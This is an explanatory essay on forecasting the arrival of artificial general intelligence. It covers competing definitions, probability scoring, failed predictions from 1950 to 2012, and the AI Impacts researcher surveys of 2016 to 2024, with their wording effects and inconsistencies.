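# Can the Arrival of Artificial General Intelligence Be Forecast?

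## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and survey teams, forecasting platforms, modelling groups and company executives now do the same. Published forecasts, called timelines, range from the next year or two to well into the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters often use "AGI" to mean different things.

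Most AI systems before the 2020s were narrow, meaning that each performed one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or sorting mail. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term AGI in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, because they considered intelligence continuous and multidimensional, but most forecasters still predict when a single threshold will be crossed.

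### Why uneven ability makes the transition hard to date

Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, are too versatile to count as narrow but still fail at things most adults can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

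Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* by scoring two OpenAI models on ten cognitive abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. No model can reach 100 until that problem is solved, and the totals don't show when that will happen. A straight line through them reaches 100 before 2030 only by assuming that the total keeps rising at the same rate, although the memory score has not risen at all and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also listed continuous learning and memory among the unsolved problems in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

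Newer systems fall short in ways that are harder to measure. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for an original piece of research. The model chose a question, found public data and estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% after the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, and he judged it unpublishable as it stood. He calls such a system "Jagged AGI". There is no agreed measure of shortfalls in taste or judgement, so forecasters cannot use the trend to estimate when they will close.

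### Three definitions side by side

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked published AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues say an AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they base their definition on tests of ten abilities. The abilities come from a standard theory of human intelligence, and the tests are of the kinds psychologists use to measure them.

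| | HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Charter (OpenAI) | AGI Score (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine must do | Every task | Most economically valuable work | Ten groups of cognitive tests |
| Human standard | Human workers | Humans | A well-educated adult |
| Must it cost less than a person? | Yes | No | No |
| Does physical work count? | Yes | Yes, where it has economic value | No |
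| What would settle the matter | No test named | No test named | A score of 100% |

Suppose a company builds software that outperforms lawyers, programmers, accountants and managers, and that jobs of this kind make up most of the economy by value. The software meets the charter's standard, but it does not qualify as HLMI because it cannot wire a new house. Suppose also that it retains nothing from one job to the next except what it writes down in files. Even though it does most of the paid work in the country, it fails the test-based definition, because it scores zero for long-term memory storage and its AGI Score therefore cannot exceed 90%.

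Conversely, a system with a score of 100% would have the general knowledge and reasoning of an educated adult but might know nothing about anaesthesia or tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out such specialised know-how, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines" in the plural, so on a literal reading ten thousand narrow machines, each the best at one task, would satisfy it even if none of them were general.

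One added word can change what is being forecast. RAND (2025), in a report with the Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI by "most economically useful cognitive work", and the word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing and the manual part of surgery. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term's meaning has drifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

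The definition based on tests is the easiest to check, and it draws objections for that reason. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, argued in 2019 that a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) measures skill, and that enough training data lets developers give a system skill without any general ability to reason; *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets out his argument. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Averaging does no harm at exactly 100%, where every ability must be complete, but it makes a score of 57% a poor guide to how much progress is still needed.

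### In the laboratory, in use, in the economy

Even forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI have to choose which moment to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it and possibly without public knowledge. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. Transformation begins when the capability measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

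Researchers disagree about how long the gaps last. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The factory figure measures the delay before a payoff, while the ChatGPT figure measures how fast people tried a product, so the comparison is indirect. Software can spread in weeks and still take years to change how a firm works. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI might help deploy itself, which would shorten the delay.

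The arrival of HLMI is the earliest of the three events. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and they counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before any machine performs it. The last event is the arrival of "transformative AI", a term from Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several influential forecasting models estimate when that event will happen, and their results often appear beside HLMI dates as if they were comparable.

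### Dates as probabilities

A forecast is better given as a probability distribution over dates than as a single year, because no one knows enough to name the year. The distribution gives a probability that the event happens by 2030, a higher one by 2040, and so on, and may include some probability that it never happens. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the averaged curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Newspapers usually print only the median date, which is the year at 50%, but half the probability is that the event happens later or never.

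A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two people may both give a median of 2040, but one puts an 80% chance on AGI arriving between 2035 and 2050, while the other puts 80% on the period from 2028 to 2100. If AGI has not arrived by 2051, the first forecast will have done badly, but AGI could still arrive within the second person's range.

A forecast can be scored only after its question is resolved, meaning settled against criteria written in advance. "Will an AI system score above 90% on this named exam by the end of 2025?" can be resolved this way, but "When will machines reach human-level intelligence?" cannot until someone specifies what would count. Sarma and colleagues note that a target concrete enough to resolve is usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and so easier to reach, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

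With many resolved questions one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. For a single question the usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the claim that an AI system will pass a certain medical exam by December. If one does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Over ten such questions of which seven come true, the average is 0.21. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so even perfect calibration at 70% earns only a modest advantage.

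A forecaster does best on average by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is q but state p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second does not depend on p, so stating any number other than q raises the expected score, which makes it worse.

A forecast with a median date of 2047 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. By the same arithmetic, it scores 0.25 whether or not AGI has arrived by that year. To assess the forecast's accuracy, a scorer needs the probabilities it gave for other years.

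### No AGI date has a score yet

Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he gave no definition or test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Nobody has established that AGI exists by the criteria most forecasters use, so no forecast of its arrival date can yet be counted as correct.

So far, only forecasts that put AGI too early can be shown to be wrong. A confident forecast of AGI by 2000 has failed, but a confident forecast that AGI will not arrive before 2080 can fail only if it arrives sooner. The record to date may therefore make late forecasts look safer than they are. Even the arrival of AGI would not show which forecasters are reliable, because it would be a single event that someone could predict correctly by luck.

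In response, Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by robustness. They give high ratings to growth in the computing power used for training, capital investment in AI, and the general shift of timelines towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data. Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get low ratings.

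The ratings cover each signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy on dates. Computing power and money are inputs, and a forecaster still has to guess what they will produce. The high rating for the movement of timelines is harder to accept because it depends on surveys, markets and models being independent of one another. The same review warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives and may therefore make the same errors.

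The review also needs checking because language models drafted most of its text under the direction of its human authors, who report that they had to correct false citations. Its survey medians and AGI Scores match the original papers, but two of its descriptions do not. In one place, it describes the HLMI result of Grace and colleagues in looser wording, about "most human professions", that comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It also treats full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues use the term for every occupation being fully automatable, and they told respondents to consider only feasibility.

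The slip matters because it explains away the 69-year gap between the median forecasts for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (2116). That gap might make sense if full automation required deployment, but both questions were about feasibility, so the gap is a reason to be cautious about the answers.

### Four indirect tests

The oldest evidence about AGI forecasts comes from predictions whose dates have passed. If a prediction was specific enough to fail, we can usually tell whether it was right. This test can only identify forecasts that were too early, and it provides little evidence about a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of AGI by the date that passed.

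Forecasters can be scored on short-range questions, such as benchmark results or product releases a few months or years ahead. Once settled, these questions provide many examples of both events that happened and events that didn't, which expired predictions lack. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on questions of six to 24 months. But a person who is well calibrated on next year's exam scores may still be badly wrong about general intelligence in 2045, and no one has data showing how often this happens.

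Forecasts can be tested for consistency between wordings of one question without waiting for the outcome, though a consistent forecaster may still be wrong. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so HLMI and full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time, and answers 69 years apart cannot both be good estimates of it. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause of the gap, but they mention several possibilities, including that respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science only in the HLMI question, and that some may have considered adoption when answering the labour question despite being told not to.

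The remaining test is how a forecast is revised. A forecast should change with new evidence, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next change, because anyone who expects to say 60% next year has reason to say 60% today. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster has been slow to take in the evidence, and a single large revision suggests that the earlier date was based on very little evidence. The median HLMI date in the 2023 survey was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This counts against the 2022 date, and it is also a reason to be less confident in the 2023 date, which came from the same method.

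## Predictions made between 1950 and 2012

The best-known failed predictions of human-level AI come from the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many of them to their original texts to read them in context. The table lists six, made by the AI research founders Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky and the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good.

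| Year | Author | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| 1960 | Simon | By 1980 machines will have the technical ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will design better machines and take over the hardest problems of science; "my guess" is 1978 | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | It is "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" will appear "within the twentieth century" | 2000 |
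| 1967 | Minsky | "Within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine will appear "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 |

Minsky did not say how long a generation is, and 30 years is a generous reading. None of the six predictions came true on time. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

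### What the predictors committed themselves to

Writers often date Simon's sentence about "any work" to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. I think this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when machines are better at every job.

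Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be "technologically" capable of any work. He used comparative advantage only to work out which jobs they would take. Later surveys make the same distinction between feasibility and adoption.

Good was more careful. If "more probable than not" means 55%, his 1965 claim has a Brier score of 0.55², or about 0.30, which is only slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. He also lengthened his expected wait from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years by 1970, after eight years without a breakthrough.

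In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". This is the most extravagant quotation of the period, but it may have been invented. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article has other errors. He claimed that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely negotiate a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that success would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so what Minsky really expected in 1970 remains uncertain.

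Some of the early optimism rested on several researchers' belief that a program able to play chess brilliantly would contain the core of human intelligence. By the mid-1970s most of the field had found that methods suited to simplified problems failed on larger ones, and few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Investment boomed again in the early 1980s, but mainly because of expert systems, narrow programs for tasks such as configuring computer orders. A boom in AI is therefore not always evidence of a failed AGI forecast.

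### Michie's poll of 1972

Not all researchers agreed with the famous predictors. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives lower figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62 and are probably numbers of people. If so, only one person expected success within ten years.

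Michie gave few details of the method. *Michie Survey*, a page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the same project, notes that the form apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected a wait of 30 years therefore could not answer accurately. The respondents also do not seem to have stated how confident they were.

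The poll still counts against the idea that everyone in early AI expected quick success, since it covers about ten times as many people as the surviving public statements from before 1980. Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers could still come true as of January 2015. The 50-year answers have since run out, in 2022, without AGI, so only the 42% who said more than 50 years could still be right. Although most respondents were more cautious than Simon or Minsky, a majority still predicted AGI too early.

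### Ninety-five predictions in one database

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so studies of the decades between have to rely on predictions that individuals chose to publish. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known of these studies. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

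Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave with 50% probability, or the median expert's year from a collection of expert opinions. He used dates for partial or superintelligent AI without adjusting them. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or an end date.

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results before they looked at the data. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. A person who predicts the arrival of AI does so once or a few times and usually gets no feedback at all. The dates were indeed scattered, often 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala reported four further findings:

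- Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.
- Of 33 non-expert predictions, 13 (39%) fell in the same range, and the two distributions looked almost identical.
- The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.
- Predictors did not tend to place AI at the end of their own lives, a habit known as the Maes-Garreau law. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

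In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones. But by their own figures, about two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range that supposedly everyone chooses, 15 to 25 years ahead.

### What survived re-examination

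The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" but none for whether the predictor was an expert. Exactly 62 entries carried the "expert authority" label. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist, counted as an expert. Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

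Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Among researchers working directly on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He still saw a preference for that range in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The differences between groups undermine the claim that expertise doesn't affect predictions, but they don't show that any group is more accurate.

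AI Impacts also cleaned the database, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single predictions, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and it added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 by AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 by other AI researchers. With so few predictions, the 18-year gap is only a rough guide, but one would expect such a gap if people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

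In the cleaned data, predictions made before and after 2000 had similar timelines, but most were made within 20 years of one another, so a change would be hard to detect. The six predictions from before 1980 all had timelines shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter by luck only about 1.6% of the time, or (½)⁶. The early public statements were therefore probably unusually optimistic.

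Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions has a less obvious flaw. Short-range predictions fail sooner, so they should be overrepresented among the failures even if people's habits haven't changed. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of these failures but only a third of all the predictions. AI Impacts therefore argues that a close match between the failed predictions and the full set suggests a change in habits, and cannot show that recent predictors repeat old mistakes.

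Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the database came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of these groups knew one another's views, so their predictions are not independent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality by 2018.

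People are also more likely to volunteer a prediction when it is exciting. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts estimated that public statements are less than a decade too optimistic because predictions of early arrival are more likely to be recorded, and that selecting optimistic groups shifts the median by around two decades. These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody knows the true date.

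A 2006 poll shows how much results can depend on who is asked and what they are asked. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field. The 123 respondents were asked when, at the earliest, machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said in more than 50 years, another 41% said never, and only 7% said in 25 years or less.

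### Can an honest forecaster always say twenty years?

People often joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala describe an unflattering explanation: a 20-year prediction makes the predictor's work seem relevant but can't be checked until it is too late to embarrass them. AI Impacts points out that the pattern is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems, because some reasonable forecasts also put the event the same number of years away however much time passes.

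The simplest such forecast assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, h. The probability that AI has not arrived after t years is then

e^(−ht)

The median wait is the time at which this probability falls to one half, which gives

t = ln 2 / h

If the chance of arrival, h, is a constant 3.5% a year, the median wait is 0.693 / 0.035, or about 20 years. The formula does not include elapsed time, so the median wait stays the same after each year without an arrival, as it does for a radioactive atom that has not decayed. A forecaster who held this view in 1960, 1980 and 2000 could consistently have answered "20 years" each time.

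The median date in this example gets one year later every year. These small delays balance the 3.5% chance each year that AI would arrive and bring the date forward to the present. They are therefore not a sign that the forecaster is slow to take in evidence, although repeated revisions in one direction usually are.

The calculation also shows why counting failed predictions can exaggerate the evidence against forecasters. Fifteen people who gave dates before 2012 were all wrong because of the same fact, that AI had not arrived, so their failures were not fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

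The 3.5% figure may still have been a poor estimate. With that h, the chance of no arrival in 50 years is e^(−1.75), or about 17%, which is not low enough to rule the estimate out but should make the forecaster doubt it. Suppose a forecaster begins by giving equal odds to h = 3.5% and h = 1%. At the lower rate, the chance of 50 years without arrival is about 61%, so after those years the forecaster should give the higher rate only a 22% chance. Their median wait grows from about 35 years to about 52. A forecaster who was unsure of h should therefore have predicted longer waits as time passed, as Good did, unless progress in the field gave a reason not to.

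The defence also fits only some theories of how AI will come about. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning steady work and money, from "insight", meaning new ideas that nobody can schedule. A constant chance is a plausible model of waiting for an insight. But if AI needs a known amount of work or computing power, the wait should shrink as people do the work. Someone who predicts AI from the growth of computing power and still says "20 years" two decades later has misjudged either how much computing power AI needs or how fast computing power grows.

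Confident predictions fare much worse. If arrival within 20 years is 90% likely and the rate is constant, that rate is about 11.5% a year, and the chance of 50 years without success is only 0.3%. Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced", and Simon expressed no doubt about his 20-year prediction. Fifty years without success is plausible if 20 years was offered as an even bet, but it counts strongly against predictions as confident as theirs.

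### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, then published a short account in 2014 and the full paper in 2016. A preprint copy is dated 2025, which can make the results seem much newer than they are. To capture uncertainty, they asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom called this HLMI, but later surveys used the term for a harder target.

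Müller and Bostrom's survey produced median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI or its risks that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised in Oxford. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among those 72 and 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on who was in the sample. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed a random selection of other non-respondents and got three more replies, too few to show whether non-respondents expected later dates.

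The averages also leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. Counting them would push the 90% date later. Müller and Bostrom presented the results as a record of what experts believed and warned against treating them as well-founded predictions.

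## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

More than two fifths of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended conferences that the two had hosted or organised. AI Impacts chooses its respondents more openly, by writing to every researcher it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues. Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She has kept the questions "nearly identical", according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers can be compared over time.

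### Who received the surveys and who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2016 survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2022 survey went to authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues, some of which cover AI outside machine learning, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

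The 2024 survey used the same six venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. AI Impacts' notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, wrongly describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, since 2,778 took part in 2023.

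| Survey | Venues | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published by AI Impacts, gives the 2022 HLMI date as 2059. That figure is sometimes still cited, though later data cleaning moved the date by a year. AI Impacts keeps the survey short by putting most questions to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour.

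The response rate has halved since 2016. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey and would have answered differently. Grace replies to this kind of objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid people to take part. An analysis of 199 other surveys suggests that a survey sent to this many people would get a response rate of about 10%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This last result answers the objection well for the risk estimates, but it doesn't test whether the forecast dates are biased.

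There is some evidence of how nonresponse affected the forecast dates. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but people with that background were only 84% as likely as average to reply. Because they were underrepresented, the published date is slightly too late. In 2016, people who did not reply had been in the field longer than those who did (11.1 years versus 8.6) and had been cited more. These differences probably had little effect on the forecast, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's HLMI date.

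Portfolio reports that Grace's team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. If these researchers share their employers' expectations, including more of them would make the forecast date earlier. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

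### How three answers become a date

The curve that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, starts at zero and rises towards 100%. With only two parameters the curve usually can't pass through all three points, so the program picks the one with the smallest squared errors. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that HLMI has arrived within t years, the combined forecast from N respondents is

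F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This date can differ from the one the middle respondent would give. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040, although two of the three expect HLMI sooner. A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

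The 2016 forecasts for full automation of labour depend heavily on how the answers are summarised. The average of the respondents' probability curves reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years. Among respondents who were asked to name years, the median answers were 50 years for a 10% chance and 100 years for 50%. Averaging the curves makes the 10% date earlier because a few people expect automation very soon, and the 50% date later because others expect it centuries from now.

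AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey answers using several alternative methods. It found that more flexible curves hardly change the combined forecast, but that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean changes it a great deal. The author has "very low" confidence that the median would be an improvement, and most strongly recommends showing the range of individual answers, which a single date conceals.

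### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both are ways of asking for points on the same curve, so someone who says the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should also say that the chance within 20 years is 50%.

But the answers differ widely. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who named probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. AI Impacts assigned people to the two wordings at random, so a difference this large must come mainly from the wording.

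The same effect appeared in 2016, when people who named years predicted waits about 29% shorter than people who named probabilities, after allowing for region, seniority and other characteristics. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their date of 2047 combines 2040, from asking for years, with 2057, from asking for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which in 2023 would have produced a date of 2040.

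### Thirteen years earlier after fourteen months

The HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved from 2060 to 2047 over the next fourteen months. The wording effect does not explain this shift, because AI Impacts gave both wordings equal weight in both years. Even the wording that tends to produce later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. AI Impacts also found no notable effect on the results from the four added venues.

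The most likely cause is the release of new AI systems between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and several competitors followed, which gave researchers good reason to revise their views. But their answers to narrower questions changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both surveys, and the predicted dates moved earlier by only one year on average. For 11 of the tasks, the date moved later.

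Some of this difference arises because distant dates have more room to move than near ones. It is still hard to see what the respondents learned that moved their forecast for machines better than people at every task 13 years closer but barely changed their forecasts for individual tasks. They may estimate the nearer tasks from what they know of current systems, but have little besides a general impression of the field's speed to go on for HLMI. If so, the HLMI date will shift as news about AI changes that impression.

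Researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, they became less inclined to expect HLMI very soon, although the median date stayed still.

The median in the 2024 survey was 2042, five years earlier than in the previous one. All three revisions since 2016 have moved the median earlier, by 1, 13 and 5 years. Three revisions are too few to prove much, but they give some reason to think that researchers have been slow to take in the evidence and that the next survey will produce an even earlier date.

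Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research with no special skill in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. They also note that averaging many noisy guesses can produce a fairly accurate one. This works when the errors are independent, but researchers who watched the same product launches probably share many of their errors. Grace advises readers in the *FAQ* to treat the dates as rough estimates.

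### One event, two dates

In all four surveys, not just the 2023 one, respondents have put full automation of labour between 56 and 104 years after HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later. Taken alone, the HLMI answers suggest that researchers' views were stable, while the labour answers suggest that they had become much more sceptical.

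The 2016 answers about single occupations are even harder to reconcile. North American respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 74 years, but put the automation of AI researchers 124 years away. A machine that could do every task could also do AI research. Respondents from Asia put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, but the automation of all occupations, including AI researcher, 104 years away. The curve fitting could have produced the five-year gap in the Asian answers, but not the 50-year gap in the North American ones.

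Besides possible misunderstandings about adoption and disruption to science, Grace and colleagues point to the order of the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. The most common answers in 2023 were jobs in computing and mathematics. The HLMI group gave its forecasts without first being asked to think of hard cases.

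If the list of jobs causes the gap, it is unclear which date is more reliable. Thinking about particular obstacles often corrects a hasty estimate, which favours the later date. But people who have just picked the hardest job they can think of may overestimate how long it will take to automate. Putting the same list before the HLMI question would show how much of the gap the list causes.

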